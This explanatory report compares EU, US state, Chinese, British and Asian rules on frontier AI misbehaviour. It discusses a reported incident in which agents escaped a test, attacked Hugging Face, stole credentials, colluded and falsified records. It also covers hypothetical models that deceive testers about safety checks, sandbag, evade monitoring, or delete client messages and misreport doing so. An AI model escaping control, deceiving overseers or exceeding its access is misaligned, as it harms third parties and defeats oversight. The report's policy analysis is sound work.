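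The appendix also lists ten propensities, which it describes as tendencies to show certain behaviours. Some are ordinary failures, such as unreliable performance, discriminatory bias and making things up. Others closely match what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

| Propensity in Appendix 1 | Conduct in the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent | Agents attacked Hugging Face although their instructions allowed only a given target |
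| Tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, such as deceiving | About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified records |
| Lawlessness | Agents took credentials and copied private code |
| Colluding with other AI models | About 1,200 agents shared a message board, and some coordinated the attack |

Lawlessness, the most unusual entry, is the Code's term for a model acting with too little regard for the "legal duties that would be imposed on similarly situated persons", or for other people's legally protected interests. A model has no legal duties of its own, so the test is what the law would require of a human in the same position. An employee who found a stranger's password online and used it to copy private files would probably break the law in most of Europe. A model that does the same shows lawlessness.

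The glossary's definition of deception covers behaviour that systematically gives others false beliefs, including cases where a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms.

These are the most direct references to misbehaviour anywhere in the EU's rules on AI, but their legal role is modest. The appendix calls the propensities "potential" sources of systemic risk, which a developer has to take into account when it identifies risks. A signatory whose model colludes with other models has not broken the Code, but it must analyse that behaviour. The Commission's answers on agents also suggest that its attention in April 2026 was on matters other than propensities. They cite seven places in the Code that bear on agents, and these concern capabilities, tools, human oversight, interactions with other AI, safeguards and test methods. None comes from the list of propensities, though the Commission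 offered the seven only as examples.

### A model that deceives its testers

A developer two months from releasing a model might give it 2,000 programming tasks and find that in 60 of them, or 3%, the model reported to the testers that it had run safety checks it had skipped.

The developer ran the test when it did because its own framework called for one at that stage of training. A company with a different framework might have found the problem later. Once found, the problem clearly belongs under loss of control, a risk category that every signatory must assess and that lists deception as a possible origin. The developer might object that 3% is too rare to count as systematic, but that would be hard to maintain if the false reports clustered in tasks with slow checks, because they would then follow a pattern.

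The developer now writes a scenario. For example, a customer might use the model to maintain software that monitors other AI agents, and a false report might hide a fault in that software. The evaluations used to estimate the risk must minimise the chance that the model deceives the evaluators, which is difficult here because the model has just deceived them. Suppose the developer rates the probability as low and the severity as high.

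Whether that is acceptable depends on a threshold that the developer set itself. For the four compulsory risks, the Code requires measurable levels defined by capabilities, and the developer "may additionally incorporate" propensities. Two companies could therefore treat the same model differently:

- Company A has a level that begins when a model can evade monitoring throughout a week-long task. Its model manages about an hour, so it stays below the level however often it deceives testers.
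- Company B has the same level but adds a limit on deception of 1% of test runs. The model exceeds the limit, and B has to act before release.

Company A's decision must take account of everything the analysis found, including the 60 runs, and the company must explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office might find the explanation weak, but the Code contains no figure that the model exceeded.

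The Code allows companies to update their frameworks, so B could raise its limit from 1% to 5% shortly before a release. It would have to record the reason and give the AI Office the new version within five business days, which would make the change visible. CSET's argument that setting the levels in advance stops such adjustments is therefore only partly true.

Suppose B retrains the model instead, and the rate of false reports falls to 0.2%. The Code's example of a limitation that a company should disclose is that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. So the lower rate could mean that the model deceives less often or that testers catch it less often. B has to describe this limitation in its report and repeat the assessment before it can go ahead.

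The report must contain all results relevant to the risk and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. If 3% of runs were deceptive, five random samples would include none of them about 86% of the time. To address this, the Code also requires any runs that materially help to explain a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. A company would break its commitments if it left out the 60 runs, but if it included them it could release the model on the day it filed the report.

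| Step | What the Code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Testing during training | Quick tests must take place throughout the model's life | When they take place |
| Identification | Loss of control is always on the list | Which scenarios to write, and in how much detail |
| Analysis | State-of-the-art evaluations and an estimate of probability and severity | The format of the estimate |
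| Acceptance | Measurable levels based on capabilities, with a safety margin | Where the levels lie, and whether deception counts towards them |
| Mitigation | Safeguards must be appropriate, followed by a new assessment | Which safeguards to use |
| Release | The AI Office receives a justification | Whether to release |

Article 55 and the Code require a process for managing risk, but neither prohibits a model from deceiving the people who test it. A developer that finds the 3%, analyses it properly and gives a reasonable justification can release the model lawfully, while one that skipped the assessment would breach Article 55 even if its model never deceived anyone. The Act limits results elsewhere, as in its new ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent, but it has no equivalent for the conduct of models.

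### Flexibility and its critics

Carey considers this openness a basic flaw. He argues that the term "systemic risk" stands in for not knowing what general-purpose models will do, and that the EU made this uncertainty permanent by writing the term into law. The thresholds don't specify which harms the law is meant to prevent, and they are backward-looking because they are based on existing models. He compares the Act with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets to show how a law that depends on unsettled science can lock in a mistake. Those rules were meant to protect stocks by letting small fish escape, but scientists later questioned whether catching the large fish was any better, since it left a poorer genetic stock.

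Carey's second objection is that the Act lets the companies that create risks define them. Developers have the expertise, so they will tend to recognise the risks they can measure and overlook those that are harder to measure, such as threats to fundamental rights. He was writing about the third draft of the Code, which had moved fundamental rights to a list of optional considerations. The final version makes them one of the five headings that every signatory must work through, but threats to them are still not among the four compulsory risks.

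The drafters answer that nobody yet knows the best way to test and secure these models, a problem their recitals call an evolving challenge. The Code therefore ties many duties to the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. The duties become stricter as methods improve, without a new law, whereas a fixed list of tests from July 2025 would have been out of date long before agents began to share message boards. The drafters also want to leave room for companies that find a better or cheaper way to reach the same level of safety.

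This is a good argument for flexible methods but a weaker one for letting each company choose how much risk is acceptable. Uncertainty about how to measure deception doesn't justify letting the company that profits from a release decide how much deception is tolerable. A regulator could set a provisional limit and revise it, as the Commission is supposed to do with the compute threshold. But CSET reports that almost no developer had defined acceptable levels of risk before the Code, so a self-chosen level that the AI Office can read is still progress. A limit on one measured rate would also give developers a reason to train their models to do well on that test.

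The chairs of the drafting group share some of Carey's worries. In the statement they published with the Code, they called for a review about every two years, a better way to decide which models belong in the top tier, and far more staff for the AI Office. They described the Code as only one part of a wider system and asked the Commission to build the rest.

Carey's remaining objection is that these duties stop at the model's developer, although the harm occurs in the systems that other firms build on the model. The Code narrows this gap somewhat by requiring a developer to consider the software and tools it can foresee others connecting to its model, and to test the model under similar conditions. But the developer cannot control which mailboxes the software firm later lets the assistant access. Carey concedes that the obvious remedy, more duties for firms further down the chain, would heavily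 burden small companies.

Khutsishvili (2025) argues in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* that the Act borrows the vocabulary of AI safety research but not its central ideas of alignment, control and corrigibility (a model's openness to correction by people). This is true of Article 55, which mentions none of them, but less true of the Code, which companies can choose whether to sign and which names misalignment and resistance to goal modification.

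### Who signed, and what a signature proves

According to Uuk, more than twenty companies have signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to comply.

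Signing the Code, or even following it, does not entitle a company to a presumption that it complies with the Act. Article 55(2) reserves that presumption for European harmonised standards, although CSET wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity". Until such a standard is published, providers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, which is a weaker position. A company that relies on the Code still has to follow it in practice, and the Commission can conclude that it did not.

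Refusing to sign the Code does not remove any duty either. A provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, with fines among its powers, and models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If Meta releases a new model above the threshold in the EU, it has to assess loss of control or explain to the Commission why its own method of managing systemic risk is adequate without that assessment.

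## What do American laws require of frontier developers?

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety. Frontier developers' duties come mainly from very similar laws in California, New York and Illinois. Each law requires large developers to publish their own rules for managing catastrophic risk and to follow them. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois gives developers until 2028 to publish their rules.

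### Three versions of one law

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such ban, but it requires major developers to publish safety frameworks. According to the legislature's findings at the start of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

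New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in 2025 with a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases. According to LegiPlex (2026), amendments that became law on 27 March 2026 replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's law and without the ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and sets lower fines.

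Illinois followed with SB 315. The bill had wide support in both parties, passing the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026), five days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face.

All three laws cover the same frontier developers, meaning companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

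Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up could therefore train one of the world's most capable models and have few duties until its revenue passed that threshold. The AI Act has no revenue test for its systemic-risk tier.

According to Crowell & Moring, the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in these states, even if the developer is based elsewhere. That includes practically every major developer in the world.

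### Does evading control count as a catastrophic risk?

Evading control does count, provided that the possible harm is large enough. The three laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

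- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The weapons item mainly concerns misuse. The other two describe model conduct, regardless of what the model was sold for. The comparison with human crimes resembles the EU Code's entry on lawlessness, though the American list of crimes is much shorter.

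OpenAI's agents did two of these things in July 2026, when they left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face with no person supervising them. The damage was far below $1 billion, and nobody was hurt. But the definition refers to a risk, so a developer cannot dismiss an escape because it did little damage. The developer has to ask whether the next one could foreseeably cause harm on the scale the law describes, for example by disabling a hospital network, and after July 2026 it would be hard to call that question far-fetched.

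None of the laws explains what "evading" control means. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox surely qualifies. A model that falsely tells its testers it ran safety checks is a less clear case, because it has misled the people in charge of it but they can still retrain it or switch it off. The laws separately cover some deception of this kind in their definitions of a critical safety incident, which developers must report.

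The definition excludes much misbehaviour that the AI Act might cover. If the same office assistant deleted client messages at 5,000 accountancy practices, the total loss could be enormous, but a court might well treat this as 5,000 incidents rather than one. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage to property, and harm to fundamental rights is also excluded, although it can count under the AI Act.

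### The company writes the rules

The main duty of a large frontier developer is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. This document resembles the one that signatories of the EU Code send to the AI Office. It has to cover ten topics, including:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards the company applies, and how it reviews them before a release;
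- its use of outside evaluators;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- its response to critical safety incidents;
- the management of risk from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight.

California and Illinois require a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The difference could matter in court, because a vague framework is more likely to break New York's law.

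None of the three states requires a threshold or safeguard. The topic on thresholds mentions only capabilities, as do the Code's compulsory risk levels, so a company need not set a limit on how often its model deceives people. A company could describe its approach to outside evaluators by writing that it rarely uses them.

The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's report contains little more than contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. Illinois also requires those summaries in a machine-readable format.

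In the earlier example, a developer's model falsely reported safety checks in 3% of test runs. If the developer's framework rules out releasing a model with a rate above 1%, releasing this one breaks California law, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty. If the framework has no such limit, the release is lawful as long as the developer follows whatever procedure it did write down and reports honestly.

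The developer could also change the framework. It must publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but none of the laws requires it to publish before acting on the change. In theory, a company could raise its limit from 1% to 5% on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new limit three weeks later. Under the EU Code, the AI Office would receive the new version within five business days.

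This manoeuvre is risky because another provision bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks. A company that left the old 1% limit on its website while applying a 5% limit would have trouble defending the page, even though the laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The transparency report would also be due on the Tuesday and must summarise the results of the risk assessment.

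This arrangement gives developers a reason to promise little, because a developer that promises less has fewer commitments to break. Publication gives them a reason to promise more, since customers, journalists and rival companies can read a framework and point out that it promises little. The strength of that pressure is uncertain, but it presumably affects companies that sell to banks and hospitals more than those with little reputation for caution to lose.

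Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows its framework, so the laws of California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to certain colleagues. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer who thought a test should stop after an alert like that of 27 June could use the channel, but a monthly update is slow when agents can organise an attack within days.

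### Illinois sends in auditors

Illinois has gone further than California and New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this its most significant difference from the other two states' laws. The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

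The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets fairly strict terms for audits. The developer pays the auditor but may not tie payment to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no notes away.

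The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviation and recommends improvements. It also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of them have real authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state also receives the redacted copy, and the company may black out trade secrets and security details even if officials ask to see the report.

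The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the part of the law that contains the framework duty. Suppose a company's framework says that staff must halt a test as soon as an agent leaves its sandbox. If the logs showed an alert like that of 27 June, followed by advice to let the run continue, the auditor would have to record a deviation. If the framework left the decision to the on-call engineer, the same advice would comply. The auditor could still criticise the company's internal controls, but Illinois law does not require it to decide whether the framework keeps the risk acceptably low.

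Even so, an annual inspection by someone who can read the logs adds a useful check. Without it, the attorney general would usually learn that a developer had broken a promise only from an employee, an incident report or the news.

### California's voluntary verifiers

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws on outside assessment, AB 1405 and SB 813, but neither makes it compulsory. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the two laws as chapters 178 and 179 of the year's statutes, respectively.

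SB 813 creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating these organisations and the procedures for suspending them. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods and, once designated, reports on them every year.

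These organisations could look at more than Illinois's auditors do. The criteria concern their ability to assess the risks of a model or system, so a verifier might test whether agents leave their sandbox and conclude that a company's safeguards are too weak. But no developer has to hire a verifier, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

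The main legal incentive for verification comes from lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer might therefore pay for verification to strengthen its defence. That could work well for companies expecting lawsuits from customers, but a victim like Hugging Face may care more about who pays for the clean-up than about which certificate the attacker's developer holds.

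### The federal position

All three states acted while Congress did not. Pritzker said "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", and McNerney said Washington was unable or unwilling to assess AI's safety risks.

Some in Washington have instead tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The order singles out laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The frontier laws mostly require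 disclosure, so they are an obvious target. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it. New York's law covers only models developed or operated in the state, which MultiState suggests may help it withstand legal challenges.

All three states also let developers meet some or all state requirements by following federal rules. In California and New York, a developer can satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has designated. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its entire law, but only if that rule also requires equivalent independent audits. If Congress passed a law without such audits and did not override state law, Illinois's audit requirement would still apply.

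The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, is the federal body closest to the subject. It was the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. It works with developers through voluntary testing agreements and does not license models. Its work could still affect state law indirectly, because every framework must describe how the company takes national standards into account.

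The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Its definition of an adverse incident includes loss of control and scheming, in which a system deceives the people overseeing it. If the bill passed, the United States would have a pre-release check that the EU lacks, and it would address misbehaviour by AI systems as well as misuse by people.

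The newest federal measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the companies would "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. State law may give the accord limited legal effect, because a frontier developer that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor checking its catastrophic-risk controls could breach the state bans on misleading statements.

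### How the state laws compare with the AI Act

The table compares the main duties. For the EU, the entries on frameworks and model reports describe compliance through the voluntary Code of Practice.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025 for new models |
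| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Every provider of a systemic-risk model |
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions, and detailed | Public, with redactions | Unredacted to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
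| Duty to reduce risk | Follow own framework | Follow own framework | Follow own framework | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release | To the AI Office, by release or shortly after |
| Who checks | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Annual auditor and attorney general | AI Office |

The main difference is in the row on reducing risk. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, whatever their own documents say. The Commission can therefore conclude that a developer did too little even if it followed its framework perfectly. An American attorney general who thought a developer had done too little would have to show that it broke its own rules, misled the public or published a document that omits required topics.

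New York comes closest to having a supervisor. Its law creates an office, funded by large developers, inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can write regulations and may consider requiring companies to send it more information, such as their frameworks. Its power extends to further reporting and publication, but the law does not clearly let it reject a framework because the safeguards are too weak.

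The two approaches differ less in practice than the legal texts suggest. Companies choose their own risk thresholds under the EU Code as well, and the AI Office does not approve releases. A developer that sells in both markets will probably write one framework for both, so the Commission's objections could also change the framework Californians see on the company's website.

An advantage of the American laws is that they make public criticism easier. A researcher in Chicago can read a company's framework and compare it with what the company's agents did, while in the EU much of the equivalent material reaches only the AI Office. But if the company answers that its rules allowed the test to continue, state officials have no clear power to order it to write better rules.

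## How do China, the United Kingdom and other countries approach model misbehaviour?

China has strict, binding rules on the content a model shows to the public, but these rules don't cover the actions it takes. South Korea requires developers of the largest systems to manage safety risks. Japan expects companies to cooperate with the government, Singapore offers advice, and the United Kingdom tests the models that developers agree to share. None of the five has a rule in force that forbids a developer's model from breaking out of a test or deceiving its testers.

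| Country | Main instrument | Legal force | What it requires of a developer regarding the model's own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generative AI measures (2023); rules on human-like services (July 2026) | Binding | Keep illegal and harmful content out of public services |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | Binding, with low fines | Manage safety risks in systems trained with very large amounts of compute |
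| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025) | Binding, without penalties | Cooperate with government measures |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026) | Voluntary | Nothing |
| United Kingdom | No law on frontier AI | None | Nothing; testing depends on agreement |

### China regulates what a model says

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt, so a test like the one OpenAI was running in July 2026 would not be covered.

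The measures make a provider responsible for what its service generates, much as if the provider had written it. Forbidden content includes incitement to overthrow the state, promotion of terrorism and pornography. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report the matter to the authorities. Wei and Heim counted this as one of only two reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in the world at the time, along with the EU's, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

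Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, in practice most public chatbots, also need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. The provider tests its service and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which can run its own tests. A February 2024 technical document describes what to test, and a national standard based on it followed in November 2025. Both are formally recommendations, but a provider that ignored them would be unlikely to complete the filing.

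The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions. When people check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

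The office assistant from the earlier examples could pass all of this, declining every forbidden political question, and still use a partner's password to open a locked ledger. None of the 31 risks concerns what an agent does with its access.

Outputs are also much easier to judge than actions. An examiner can usually tell whether an answer is acceptable by reading it, and a filter can block it before the user sees it. The command that deletes 312 messages looks the same whether or not the clerk approved it, so the examiner has to know what the agent had permission to do, and the messages are already gone by the time anyone reads the log. A deceptive statement can also pass a content test, since "The backlog is clear" contains nothing illegal and the examiner would have to check the mailbox to discover that it is misleading.

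China's approach is stricter than the EU's in one respect, though. It sets a pass mark for the model's answers, whereas Article 55 of the AI Act prescribes a process for managing risk. Regulators could conceivably set a similar pass mark for agents, but the test would need simulated offices with restricted records and exposed passwords, which are much harder to build than a list of questions.

China's rules on human-like services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, come somewhat closer to regulating model misbehaviour. They apply to providers of services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, such as AI companions. The December 2025 draft prohibited emotional manipulation and encouragement of self-harm. It also required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide.

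Manipulation of this kind can develop without anyone intending it. A companion app might learn in training that making users feel guilty keeps them talking, and a ban on manipulation would still apply. But this harm occurs in a conversation, and the rules were not written for agents that break into servers.

The Chinese document that deals most directly with loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published with other bodies in September 2025. Its principles include preventing loss of control, and it calls for people to keep final control over AI systems. It also proposes grading risks by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, so it addresses both the use and the model. The framework isn't legally binding, but it may shape later standards.

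Chinese researchers study this kind of conduct. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, evaluated Chinese and American models for risks including strategic deception and self-replication. It found that contaminating between 1% and 5% of the training data was enough to make models dishonest in unrelated areas, and that safety reminders in an agent's instructions gave only superficial protection against changes in its behaviour. The filing procedure does not require developers to run such tests.

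### The United Kingdom tests by invitation

The United Kingdom has no law for frontier developers. Sector regulators apply their existing rules to uses of AI, and the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, studies the models. The institute can test any model that a developer shares with it, advise ministers and publish research, including findings on how models cheat at tasks. It can't force developers to share a model or delay a release.

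On 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. If the institute found that a model falsely reported safety checks in 3% of test runs, it could warn the developer, but the developer could still release the model the same day. In the EU, the developer would at least have to give the AI Office an explanation.

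Testing also depends on the American government. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving the institute access beforehand. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The institute's director told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

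Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 12 October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

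The institute is still useful. It gives developers expert testing without competing with them, and a government that understands the models can write better laws. But a state that can lose its access within a month cannot reliably check what a model does.

### The British debate on a bill

The Labour government promised an AI bill, but none has appeared. The closest is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers operators of essential services such as hospitals and water companies. It would require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In the speech of 12 October, Narayan announced changes to address loss of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that these include identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses.

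Observers disagree about how much the changes would do. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* also quotes her concern that reporting might apply only to the victims of an incident. The government tabled its amendment a week later. Smith's commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) argues that the new clause would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

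Polo was responding to the speech and Smith to the clause, which explains part of the difference. The rest depends on rules that do not exist yet. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* notes that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow the amendment. Even if Smith is right about how broad the power is, a developer has no new duty until Parliament passes the bill and ministers use that power. In early December, the government was still saying that it would pass the bill.

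Members of the House of Lords have tried to go further. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes amendments from Lord Tarassenko that would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers, and one from Lord Birt that would create a single regulator for cyber resilience. The government has so far resisted a single regulator.

A bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban artificial superintelligence. It defines this as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* The definition is based on capability, so it would cover a sufficiently dangerous model even if the model had never misbehaved. It would probably not cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The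 bill is unlikely to progress because it lacks government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The bill would create a regulator separate from the institute, with powers to require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and prohibit or suspend a model's deployment. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, whereas the EU Code and American state laws largely leave that decision to developers.

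Such a law would deal with model conduct more directly than anything now in force in the EU or the United States. Its reach is less certain because, as the committee notes, most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it would struggle to stop a developer from testing one abroad.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has not adopted the committee's plan. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that on 30 November he told senior MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point, and read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that capabilities could outpace human oversight and control. According to 10 Downing Street's official account of his evidence, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked companies to be transparent and to work with the institute.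 The account mentions no bill for frontier developers.

### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korea is the only one of these three countries with binding safety duties for the developers of powerful AI. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 32, companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI system if the compute used to train it exceeds a set threshold. They must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act's implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in the American state laws, and exceeding it is one of several conditions for the duty to apply.

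These duties don't depend on what the system is for. A developer whose agents kept leaving their sandbox would struggle to argue that it had identified and reduced the risk. But Article 32 does not name deception or any other specific conduct, so what developers must look for depends largely on the ministry's guidance. Enforcement is mild. The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a violation. For a frontier developer, that order would matter far more than the fine for ignoring it, which is at most 30 million won (about $20,000). The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

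Japan's AI Promotion Act, which Parliament passed in May 2025, requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures, but it contains no penalties and sets no safety requirements for models. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and respond with guidance and advice. If an AI office assistant deleted client messages across Japan, officials could investigate and advise the developer on what to change, but the developer could decline without penalty under the Act. Other laws, such as those on data protection, would still apply.

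Singapore has the most specific advice on agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises companies to give an agent only the tools and data it needs, make its actions traceable, and require human approval for steps that are risky or hard to reverse, such as deleting data or making payments. It also recommends testing both whether an agent completes a task and how it does so.

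An accountancy practice that followed this advice would probably still have its 312 messages, because the assistant could not have used an administrator's key or deleted anything without approval. However, the framework is voluntary and mainly for organisations that deploy agents. It covers how they can limit the damage a model can do, and leaves the developer to address the model's tendencies.

### What international bodies add

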